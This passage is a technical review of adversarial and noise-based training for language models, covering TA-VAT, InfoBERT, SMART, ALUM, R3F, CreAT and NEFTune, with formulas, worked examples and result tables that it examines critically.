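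Perturbations can be reused across batches even when the texts differ. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same idea to a related problem, splitting a language model's weights into interpretable parts. Its method trains against an adversary whose variables persist from batch to batch and receive three update steps on each. The paper calls this efficient "but not principled", because training might trap the persistent adversary at a point where it no longer finds real weaknesses. For evaluation, it therefore starts a new adversary on every batch and gives it more steps. The same precaution makes sense for any model trained with recycled perturbations. Token-aware virtual adversarial training (2021) also carries perturbations from text to text, but stores them by token in a "perturbation vocabulary", so each word has its own starting perturbation wherever it appears.

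## What changes when each token gets its own perturbation?

*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2021) introduced the perturbation vocabulary, a table with one row per token, as one of two parts of token-aware virtual adversarial training (TA-VAT). The other part limits how far each token may shift. TA-VAT uses labels throughout, so "virtual" is used loosely here.

### Two faults in the earlier methods

Li and Qiu set out to correct two faults they saw in FreeLB and similar methods. First, these methods start each batch's search from fresh random noise, which discards what earlier batches revealed about the same words. A word like "dull" carries much the same information in every film review, unlike a pixel in a given position across photographs, so a direction that damages the prediction in one review may damage it in another. Second, these methods use one radius for the whole sentence, although some words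 contribute far more to the answer than others.

A PGD step on a whole sentence divides the gradient by its total norm, so tokens with larger gradients already move further, and the complaint about the radius is only partly fair. If the gradients at three tokens have norms of 1, 2 and 4, a step of 0.1 moves the tokens by about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. A shared radius has a different drawback: it allows less movement per word as texts get longer. Spread evenly, a radius of 0.6 allows 0.19 per word in a ten-word sentence but only 0.04 in a 268-word review. TA-VAT also keeps a radius for the whole sentence, so it doesn't remove this dependence on text length.

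### TA-VAT step by step

The method adds a token-level perturbation to FreeLB. $\delta$ is still the sentence-level perturbation, and $\eta^i$ is the perturbation of the $i$-th token.

1. Before training, fill a table $V$ with small random numbers, one row per vocabulary entry and one column per embedding dimension.
2. At the start of a batch, copy each token's row from $V$ into $\eta^i_0$, and draw a random $\delta_0$.
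3. Run a forward and backward pass at $x+\delta+\eta$, and add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move each $\eta^i$ a distance $\alpha$ along its own gradient $g^i$, then multiply it by a scaling index $n^i$:

$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i_t\|}{\max_j \|\eta^j_t\|}, \qquad \tilde\eta^{\,i}_{t+1} = n^i\left(\eta^i_t + \alpha\,\frac{g^i_t}{\|g^i_t\|}\right).$$

5. Project the token-level perturbations, taken together as one long vector, back into the ball of radius $\varepsilon$.
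6. Update $\delta$ with an ordinary PGD step.
7. After $K$ rounds of steps 3 to 6, write each final $\eta^i_K$ back into its row of $V$ and update the model once.

Li and Qiu report no overhead compared with earlier methods. This holds for the number of passes, because both perturbations are added to the same embeddings. The loss therefore has the same gradient with respect to each, and one backward pass serves for both. The table is also fairly small. For BERT it has 30,000 rows of 768 numbers, or about 23 million numbers, whereas storing a separate perturbation for every IMDB training review takes about five billion.

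Suppose a sentence has three tokens whose perturbations have lengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing each length by the largest gives scaling indices of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If every gradient points along the existing perturbation, which is the best case for growth, a step of $\alpha = 0.1$ lengthens the perturbations to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying by the indices then gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5, with a combined length of 0.52. With a radius of 0.4, the projection multiplies all three by 0.76, which leaves about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.38.

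The lengths started in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and ended close to 1 : 3 : 10. In the next round the indices would be 0.1, 0.3 and 1, so the gap would widen again. Even in this favourable case, scaling shrinks any perturbation that is more than $\alpha$ shorter than the longest one in the sentence. A perturbation of length zero would have an index of zero and could never grow, so the table has to start from noise.

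### What the scaling index measures

The index depends only on the length of the perturbation that has built up so far. Step 4 divides each token's gradient by its own length, so every token moves by exactly $\alpha$ before scaling, whatever the size of its gradient. Li and Qiu's explanation, that the index gives "tokens with larger gradients" a larger bound, therefore does not match the formula.

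At the start of training, the rows of the table have almost equal lengths because each averages over 768 random numbers. A row gets longer when successive gradients for its token point the same way, and stays short when they cancel out. The index therefore favours tokens whose gradients keep the same direction. A comma with a tiny but steady gradient could end up with a larger perturbation than a decisive word whose gradient changes direction between sentences. This may still be sensible, since a steady direction suggests a weakness that many sentences share, but the index doesn't measure how important a word is in the current sentence. Li and Qiu also keep a sentence-level perturbation, which does follow gradient size.

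### One word, several roles

A perturbation stored for a word helps only if the direction that does damage in one text also does damage in others. Yang and colleagues found that perturbations of the same review are very similar from one epoch to the next, but their method stores a perturbation for each text, so the context stays the same. TA-VAT relies on the stronger assumption that a word's perturbations are also similar across different texts. Li and Qiu argue for this from intuition and do not measure it.

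Models that label the people, places and organisations in a text can be misled by names. "Obama" usually refers to a president, for example, but it is also a city in Japan. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which the name is misleading but the nearby words make the correct label clear. A BERT model trained on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news stories, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 92.2 on the ordinary test set and 75.5 on the misleading sentences. It scored 98.7 on control sentences with the same names in easier contexts, so unfamiliar text was not the cause.

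A shift that pushes "Obama" away from "person" raises the loss in a sentence about the president and lowers it in a sentence about the city. TA-VAT has one row for "Obama", so its search starts from the same perturbation in both sentences. The search can correct a bad start only slightly, because it takes two steps of 0.1 at the settings Zhu and colleagues used for SST-2. Ghaddar and colleagues instead add learnable noise to words based on whether they are names in that sentence. The noise weakens the signal from the name and makes the model rely more on context. It raised scores on the misleading sentences by about 13 points and left scores on the standard benchmarks at the same level.

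### Accuracy on ordinary text

Nearly all of Li and Qiu's experiments measure accuracy on unaltered text. The table gives their development-set results for the smaller BERT. Scores are percentages except for CoLA, where the score is again a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Plain BERT | FreeLB | TA-VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| MRPC | 84.1 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| CoLA | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
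| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.6 |

The large gains are all on tasks with little training data. Li and Qiu tested this by training on subsets of MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, and found that TA-VAT helped more with 2,000 pairs than with all 400,000. Scores on small tasks are also noisy. RTE's development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so the four-point gap between FreeLB and TA-VAT amounts to eleven pairs, and Li and Qiu don't report how much scores vary across random seeds. On the hidden test set, TA-VAT scores 71.0% and its lead shrinks to 0.9 points.

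The abstract of the conference version, *Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training in Natural Language Understanding* (2021), reports a rise in the overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but the task scores listed in the paper support a gain of about 1.5 points over plain BERT, not 2.6. The body of the paper also gives the starting score as 79.3. Li and Qiu list test scores for eight of the nine GLUE tasks. Averaging these, and taking the mean where a task has two measures, gives 80.0 for plain BERT, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for TA-VAT. If the overall score is the average of all nine tasks, a ninth score of about 65 reproduces the published 78.3 for BERT and 79.4 for FreeLB, but TA-VAT would need about 76 on that task to reach 80.9. The listed scores do support the 0.4-point lead over FreeLB that Li and Qiu report. On MRPC and STS-B, TA-VAT did no better on the test set than plain BERT.

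Li and Qiu ran FreeLB without the single dropout mask, which had accounted for a good part of FreeLB's gain in the original experiments. They ran TA-VAT without it too, so the comparison is even, but it doesn't show how far TA-VAT would lead a FreeLB run that used the mask. With ALBERT, a relative of BERT that shares weights between layers, they compared TA-VAT with Zhu and colleagues' published FreeLB results, which do use the mask. TA-VAT led by between 0.1 and 1.0 points on seven development sets and trailed by 0.2 on SST-2.

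Entity recognition should suit a token-level method because the model has to label every token. On CoNLL-2003, plain BERT had an F1 score of 95.2, FreeLB 94.9 and TA-VAT 95.4. On OntoNotes, a larger collection with 18 entity types, the scores were 87.8, 88.0 and 88.2. TA-VAT scored highest on both, and it beat FreeLB on IMDB by 95.7% to 95.4%, but these margins are too small to mean much without repeated runs. These scores also don't measure resistance to an attacker. In the paper's only test of that, TextFooler still reduced TA-VAT's accuracy to 15.8%.

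### Which part does the work?

Li and Qiu removed the stored table and the token-level constraint separately. Removing the table makes the token-level perturbations start from random noise. Without the constraint, a single ball limits the perturbation of the whole sentence, and no index is applied.

| Stored table | Token-level constraint | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 |
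| No | Yes | 73.0 | 87.5 | 60.3 |
| Yes | No | 72.5 | 87.0 | 59.5 |
| No | No | 70.0 | 86.0 | 57.5 |

Each part helps alone, and the constraint helps slightly more than the table of stored perturbations. But some of the gain may come from a larger perturbation budget. Li and Qiu applied FreeLB's radius to $\delta$ and $\eta$ separately, so together they can shift a sentence by up to $2\varepsilon$. The shift can be even larger on the first pass of a batch, because the algorithm reads the stored perturbations without projecting them, and those that were within bounds in their own sentences may exceed the radius when combined in a new one. The bottom row of the ablation results matches FreeLB exactly on RTE and MRPC, which suggests that it uses only one perturbation. If so, every other row also has a larger budget than the bottom one. FreeLB with twice the radius would have been a useful control.

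Another test separates ordinary words from the special tokens that BERT adds to every input, one at the start and one after each sentence. The classifier takes the final vector of the starting token as its input. With only the special tokens in the table, the scores were 73.5 on RTE, 87.0 on MRPC and 61.0 on CoLA. With only ordinary words, they were 73.0, 86.5 and 60.6, nearly the same as with no table. This counts against the argument about random starts, which rests on what words such as "dull" have in common across texts. Li and Qiu describe the test both as leaving special tokens out of the table and as not perturbing them, so the comparison with the first ablation is rough.

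Li and Qiu also added the finished table to BERT's original embeddings and fine-tuned without adversarial steps. RTE accuracy rose from 63.5% to 72.0%, above FreeLB's 70.0%. Tables learned on MRPC and CoLA also helped, raising RTE accuracy to 69.0% and 70.0%. Li and Qiu conclude that the table holds general information that improves the embeddings. This is surprising, because the shifts in the table were chosen to raise the loss. The experiment didn't include a random table of the same size for comparison, and RTE is a small, unstable task, so random shifts to the embeddings might have produced some of the same gain.

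### Later comparisons and a table split by role

*READ* (Li, Hogan and Shang, 2024) independently compared FreeLB and TA-VAT on relation extraction, where a model has to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, for example that a player is an employee of a club. It tested both methods on three datasets with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training data, averaging three runs each time. On unaltered text, TA-VAT was ahead in seven of the nine comparisons, behind in one and level in one. Its average lead was 0.3 points, close to the 0.4 on GLUE, and its largest was 1.0.

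READ extends TA-VAT by storing perturbations in two tables, one for tokens inside the entities and one for the surrounding context, so the same word has a different stored perturbation in each role. This is a coarse remedy for the "Obama" problem. READ also leaves a random share of the context tokens unperturbed in each batch. Each sentence has a fixed perturbation budget, so this leaves more for the entities, on which these models depend too heavily. It also gives the model clean context to learn from. The best share was usually between 5% and 15%.

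Splitting the table by role did not improve robustness, at least with only two categories, but the much simpler step of leaving some tokens clean did. On SemEval, accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 16.5% with TA-VAT, 16.3% with the split table alone, and 18.8% with the clean tokens alone or with both additions. F1 on unaltered text was between 89.0 and 89.2 in all four cases.

A master's thesis at Chulalongkorn University (แซ่ลิ้ม, 2021) also combined a sentence-level perturbation with a weighted perturbation for each token. It reports an average GLUE score of 79.5 with the smaller BERT, almost the same as FreeLB's 79.4 if both averages cover the same nine tasks.

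### Choosing tokens by the size of their gradient

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient size, which TA-VAT's index leaves out, to measure how sensitive the loss is to each token. It then trains the model's summary of the sentence to depend on tokens of moderate sensitivity.

One backward pass gives the gradient at every token's embedding, and the algorithm ranks the tokens by the length of that gradient. Wang and colleagues treat the highest-ranked tokens as fragile, since an attacker gains most by changing them. They treat the lowest-ranked tokens, often punctuation or words like "the", as uninformative. They keep a band in between, whose tokens they call anchored features. For tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another, the band runs from 50% to 90% of the ranking, so in a sentence of twenty tokens the algorithm keeps nine and drops the two most sensitive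 and the nine least sensitive. If the three tokens in the earlier example had gradient lengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, InfoBERT would keep only the middle one. TA-VAT's index instead gives the most weight to the token with the longest perturbation.

The selected tokens enter the training objective through mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and is zero when they are independent:

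$$\min_{\theta}\;\; L(\theta, x, y)\;+\;\beta n\sum_{i} I(T_i;X_i)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{k\in A} I(Z;T_k).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, $X_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens and $T_i$ is its embedding. $Z$ is the final vector representing the whole sentence, $A$ is the set of positions of the anchored features, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Computing the mutual information exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training uses bounds on it. For the last term, a small additional network scores how well an embedding fits the sentence vector, and training raises the scores of the anchored tokens relative to the discarded ones.

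The middle term is an information bottleneck, which limits how much each embedding reveals about its token. Wang and colleagues prove that reducing this information lowers an upper bound on the gap between performance on original and altered text. The bound also contains a constant that training does not reduce, so it gives a reason to limit the information but does not guarantee any particular accuracy. The simplest version they describe penalizes the average squared distance between embeddings, which draws them closer together.

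For the premise "Two woman, both sitting near a pile of poker chips, are playing cards" and the hypothesis "Two woman playing poker", the anchored words include "Two", "playing" and "poker", which are reasonable words to rely on. In other texts, the most sensitive word may be the one that determines the answer, such as "skip" in "Skip the film". InfoBERT's last term pushes the sentence vector away from such a word, although the classification loss still uses every token. The best band also varies by task, and Wang and colleagues set it at 75% to 95% for question answering.

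The InfoBERT paper tests the method's two parts separately on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to defeat language models. The larger BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary pairs, scored 26.5%. The bottleneck alone raised this to 27.7%, the anchored features alone to 28.0%, and the two together to 29.2%. FreeLB scored 27.7%, and adding the full method to it raised the score to 30.9%. Both parts therefore help, but all these scores are below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so they don't show that the model had become reliable. Used without FreeLB, InfoBERT took a third to a half less training time than FreeLB, because ranking the tokens takes one gradient and no search.

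### Token-level limits in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use parts of this idea but do not weight tokens by importance. In its GPT-2 experiments, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* perturbs each ordinary token within its own ball. All the balls in a batch have the same radius, between 5% and 10% of the average embedding norm, so a long text gets as much perturbation per token as a short one. A model also can't weaken the perturbations by learning larger embeddings, because the radius grows with them. The special token is not perturbed, although Li and Qiu had found special tokens among the most useful ones to perturb.

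*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) assigns weights to whole training examples. Existing methods for large models usually average the adversarial loss evenly over examples, which can give too little weight to rare ones with a very high loss. Li and Qiu made the same complaint about words in a sentence. Weights on examples are easier to justify than TA-VAT's index, because the loss on an example directly measures how badly the model does on it, while the length of a stored perturbation is only an indirect sign of how much a word matters.

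## Why does adversarial training raise accuracy on ordinary text?

FreeLB and TA-VAT both raise accuracy on unaltered text, which is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network was large enough to classify every training image correctly, with and without an attack, but it did worse on new images. The paper suggests that adversarial training needs more data. It constructs a problem in which one classifier is the best possible on both unaltered and attacked inputs, but adversarial training needs more examples than ordinary training to find it.

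If this explanation were right, adversarial training should lower accuracy even more on language tasks, because several GLUE tasks have fewer than 10,000 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Instead, FreeLB raised the smaller BERT's GLUE score by about a point. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that swapping words during training can also help, with higher accuracy on unaltered text in all but two comparisons.

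Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered text. They write that they turned their focus "away from the security benefits of adversarial training", and they ran no word-substitution attack. Later papers that test FreeLB as a defence are therefore evaluating it for a purpose its designers had set aside.

### SMART: penalising changes in the prediction

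A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit a few thousand labelled examples. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add two restraints to fine-tuning to prevent this. One discourages the prediction from changing when the embeddings move slightly, and the other discourages it from changing much between updates. The first restraint is a penalty $R_s$ added to the ordinary loss $L$:

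$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)+\lambda_s R_s(\theta), \qquad R_s(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the model's prediction for the $i$-th of $n$ texts, $\tilde x_i$ is a shifted copy of the text's embeddings, and $\lambda_s$ is the weight of the penalty. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. For tasks with a numerical answer, it is the squared difference. The penalty is a symmetric form of the label-free penalty in virtual adversarial training, used alongside labelled data.

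In the one-token sentiment example, the worst shift of size 0.5 lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.82 to 0.59, and the penalty is 0.25. The penalty would be the same if the correct label were "negative". In that case, a label-based search would move the embedding the opposite way, to raise the probability of the wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues allow each embedding entry to move by only $10^{-5}$. A sentence of twenty tokens has 15,360 entries in the smaller BERT, so the whole shift is at most 0.0012 long, nearly 500 times shorter than the radius of 0.6 that FreeLB used on SST-2. For such small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the penalty in effect limits how steeply the prediction changes at each training text, but it does not prepare the model for a different word.

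The second restraint, Bregman proximal point optimisation, applies at each update:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)+\lambda_s R_s(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big), \qquad \tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}.$$

The reference model $\tilde\theta_t$ is a running average of earlier versions of the model, starting from the pre-trained one. With $\beta=0.999$, it reflects roughly the last thousand updates. The added term measures how far the model's predictions on the training texts are from the reference model's, so the parameters can move freely as long as these predictions stay close. In practice, the method takes one ordinary update instead of solving each minimisation exactly.

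SMART helped the smaller BERT most where labelled data was scarce. The table gives development-set scores. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Training examples | BERT | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
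| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 |

With either restraint removed, the model kept nearly all of its 7.7-point gain on RTE, scoring 70.8% without the smoothness penalty and 71.2% without the limit on updates. The two may be interchangeable, since both stop the model from fitting a small dataset too closely. The SMART runs may also have had better-chosen training settings than the baseline. On MNLI, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, while removing the limit lowered it only to 85.4%.

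### ALUM: the same penalty in pre-training

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extended the penalty to pre-training. Their method, ALUM, minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,l\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\,l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),f(x;\theta)\big)\Big],$$

where $l$ is the loss and $y$ is the hidden token in pre-training or the label in fine-tuning. The penalty does not use $y$, which suits pre-training because a hidden word often has several good answers. In "the soup was too ___", both "hot" and "salty" fit, so it makes more sense to ask for a stable prediction than to insist on the original word. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning, took one search step, and kept the tiny radius of $10^{-5}$. They dropped SMART's limit on updates because starting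 with ordinary training made it largely unnecessary.

They first pre-trained the smaller BERT from scratch on Wikipedia for a million steps, adding the penalty for the last 500,000. Because the search slows training, they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. The table compares the three models after ordinary fine-tuning. In SQuAD, a model must find the passage of a text that answers a question, and Adversarial SQuAD inserts a misleading sentence into the text. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a description, and the wrong options were selected to fool models. The SQuAD scores are F1 and the others are accuracies.

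| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

Longer training accounts for a third to a half of ALUM's gain on the three ordinary tests, and for about a third or less on the adversarial ones. The remaining gain is more convincing than most results in this literature because the control trained for the same amount of time. ALUM also helped on text unlike Wikipedia, raising F1 for recognising names in three sets of biomedical articles by 0.8 to 2.3 points over the million-step BERT.

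Liu and colleagues then continued pre-training RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps. Ordinary training at this stage raised MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. On the ANLI test set, ALUM scored 57.0%, compared with the 49.7% that Liu and colleagues report for plain RoBERTa. Jiang and colleagues report 53.7% for the plain model on the same test, which would more than halve the gain. SMART had already scored 57.1% there with ordinary pre-training, so on ANLI the penalty helped as much in fine-tuning as in continued pre-training.

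Using the penalty at both stages raised accuracy slightly further, from 93.0% to 93.4% on the SNLI test set and from 86.2% to 86.9% on HellaSwag's development set. All the adversarial tests here are fixed collections, and none involves searching for weaknesses in the ALUM model itself.

### Smoothness, batch size or small data?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to smoothness, since a function that changes little around each training text should also do better on new texts nearby. Zhu and colleagues likewise connect FreeLB's gain to the smaller rise in loss around each example. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. On CoLA, the PGD model was about twenty times easier to disturb than the ordinarily trained one but scored higher (70.8 against 69.9). On MRPC, PGD and FreeLB both scored 91.2%, half a point below ordinary training, even though both made the model harder to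 disturb. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are not evidence that smoother models are reliably more accurate.

Another explanation applies only to FreeLB, which averages gradients over $K$ shifted copies of each text. Zhu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a method whose predictions stay the same under $T$ transformations can have a generalisation error up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. This may explain part of FreeLB's lead over PGD. It can't explain why adversarial training helps in general, because PGD updates the model on a single shifted copy and also beat ordinary fine-tuning on most GLUE tasks.

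SMART's results suggest that adversarial training works as a regulariser, meaning that it prevents overfitting when training data is scarce. Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding SMART to MT-DNN, a model trained on several tasks at once, and fine-tuning it on different amounts of SNLI data. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with all 549,367. But scarce labels can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on MNLI still rose by a point with 393,000 examples, and ALUM's gains came from pre-training on gigabytes of text.

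Liu and colleagues offer two guesses about why text differs from images. Unlabelled text may supply the additional data that adversarial training needs, and shifted embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than shifted pixels do. They tested neither guess.

How researchers choose the size of the perturbation may partly explain why adversarial training raises accuracy on text but lowers it on images. In image work, they usually fix a radius that an attacker might use and accept the loss of accuracy. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) notes that a larger radius makes image models more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. When fine-tuning language models, researchers usually choose settings by their accuracy on unaltered development text, which favours perturbations too small to reduce that accuracy. SMART's shift of 0.0012 is an extreme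 case. If researchers chose radii for text large enough to reach the embeddings of other words, the effect on accuracy might be closer to the effect on images.

### R3F: random noise in place of the search

If the benefit comes from restraint and not from finding the worst direction, random noise might do as well. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed SMART's search and kept its penalty. Their method, R3F, minimises

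$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x;\theta)\,\|\,f(x+z;\theta)\big), \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ or }\ z\sim\mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the symmetric divergence, $z$ is random noise from a normal or uniform distribution, and $\sigma$ is $10^{-5}$. A variant called R4F also rescales the weights of the output layer so that it cannot magnify differences between its inputs. Counting a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, Aghajanyan and colleagues put the cost at three units for ordinary fine-tuning, four for R3F, and six for SMART or FreeLB with one search step. The figure for R3F is optimistic, because differentiating the penalty in full takes a backward pass through both copies of the text.

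On RoBERTa-large, the best of ten R3F runs matched the published SMART result on MNLI (91.1%) and slightly beat FreeLB on CoLA (71.2 against 71.1), but fell well short of SMART on RTE (88.5% against 92.0%). These comparisons set R3F's best run against published figures, which for FreeLB are medians of five runs. When medians are compared, FreeLB leads on CoLA (71.1 to 70.6), MRPC (91.4% to 91.2%) and SST-2 (96.8% to 96.2%), and R3F leads on MNLI (91.1% to 90.6%). R3F's random noise came close to the adversarial methods but did not clearly beat them. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) nevertheless left FreeLB and SMART out of its comparisons on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both.

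Better tuning of the baseline removed much of the gap. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for longer and fixed a known flaw in how Adam, the standard optimiser, was run. Without any noise or penalty, this raised the median on MRPC from 84.4% to 89.1% and on CoLA from 66.2 to 68.4. R3F added about two more points on each.

It is also unclear what such a small amount of noise does. In the one-token example, it changes the score by at most 0.00003 and produces a penalty of about $10^{-10}$. A real network has thousands of inputs, but their random shifts largely cancel out. Fine-tuning also used dropout, and unless both passes use the same dropout mask, dropout probably changes the prediction far more than the noise does. The penalty would then mainly train the model to make predictions that change little under dropout. Running R3F with $\sigma$ set to zero would show whether the noise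 matters.

Aghajanyan and colleagues explain the gain differently. They argue that fine-tuning on one task destroys general information the model learned in pre-training, which they call representational collapse. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained only a new output layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on all six, SMART did better, and one of their own methods, R3F or R4F, did best on each. When they fine-tuned a model on several tasks in turn, it lost much more of its ability on the original task with ordinary fine-tuning than with their methods. This fits the ablation of SMART, where limiting the change between updates worked nearly as well on RTE as the penalty on shifted embeddings.

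### CreAT: directing the attack at the encoder

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports gains on some tasks and losses on others. With the smaller BERT, FreeLB, SMART and PGD all improved results on MNLI and QQP. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test built from school exams, all three lowered accuracy, from 65.3% to between 62.8% and 63.3%. On HellaSwag, PGD lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%, while FreeLB scored 36.6% or 39.8% depending on the step size. The FreeLB results support the suspicion that researchers avoid much of the lost accuracy by choosing mild settings.

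Wu and colleagues divide the model into an encoder, which turns each token into a vector that reflects its context, and a small classifier on top. On HellaSwag, PGD's perturbations raised the loss sharply but changed the encoder's vectors no more than random noise did. They had fooled the classifier and left the encoder almost untouched. CreAT therefore searches for a perturbation that disturbs both:

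$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;-\;\tau\,S\big[h(x;\theta),\,h(x+\delta;\theta)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the encoder's output, $S$ is the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed vectors, and $\tau$ sets the encoder's weight in the search. With $\tau=0$, the search is ordinary PGD. Training then minimises the losses on the original and perturbed text, weighted equally.

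A comparison on three tasks separates the effect of noise from the effect of the search. DREAM tests dialogue understanding, and AlphaNLI tests whether a model can pick which of two explanations better fits a pair of events. The scores are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
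| PGD | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| CreAT, encoder term only | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

On MNLI, noise had no effect and the search added about a point. On AlphaNLI, PGD did no better than noise, and only CreAT gave a clear gain. These results show that noise cannot replace the search in every form of training. They do not directly contradict the R3F results, because Wu and colleagues trained on labelled noisy copies and did not penalise changes in the prediction. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain necessarily comes from disturbing the encoder, but the MNLI results count against this, because PGD without the encoder term nearly matched CreAT, while the encoder term alone did worse than ordinary training.

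Wu and colleagues also used CreAT to continue the pre-training of DeBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, and then fine-tuned it normally. Its score on AdvGLUE, a set of GLUE examples altered by programs and people, rose from 59.1 to 61.1, and its accuracy on ANLI rose from 68.1% to 69.3%. Within AdvGLUE, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 63.5% on sentiment but fell from 78.9% to 72.0% on RTE. The overall AdvGLUE gain may be smaller than reported, because the averaging method that reproduces CreAT's 61.1 gives 60.0 for plain DeBERTa rather than the reported 59.1. In their control on the smaller BERT, ordinary pre-training of the same length produced 1.0 of the 3.7 points gained on AdvGLUE.

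### Does the gain persist in larger models?

In models with billions of parameters, embedding noise still improves results on some measures but not on others. The best-known method, NEFTune, adds random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites the original result, in which LLaMA-2-7B rose from 29.8% to 64.7% on AlpacaEval, which uses another model to judge answer quality. But *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports no gain from NEFTune on the OpenLLM benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning.

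Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) compared NEFTune with methods that hold a model near its pre-trained state in *Ambient LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,000 examples, using the best setting they found for each method. L2-SP penalises the distance of the weights from their pre-trained values. Their own method, Ambient SFT, keeps a softened version of the model's predictions close to the pre-trained model's. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The last column is the average relative change over eight benchmarks.

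| Fine-tuning | IFEval | MATH | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Change from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 33.8 | 53.5 | 45.6 | +9.0% |
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 24.3 | 61.0 | 36.3 | – |
| NEFTune | 65.6 | 19.7 | 58.9 | 38.4 | +0.8% |
| L2-SP | 41.8 | 35.0 | 72.3 | 45.6 | +15.3% |
| Ambient SFT | 52.3 | 40.4 | 72.3 | 43.8 | +20.3% |

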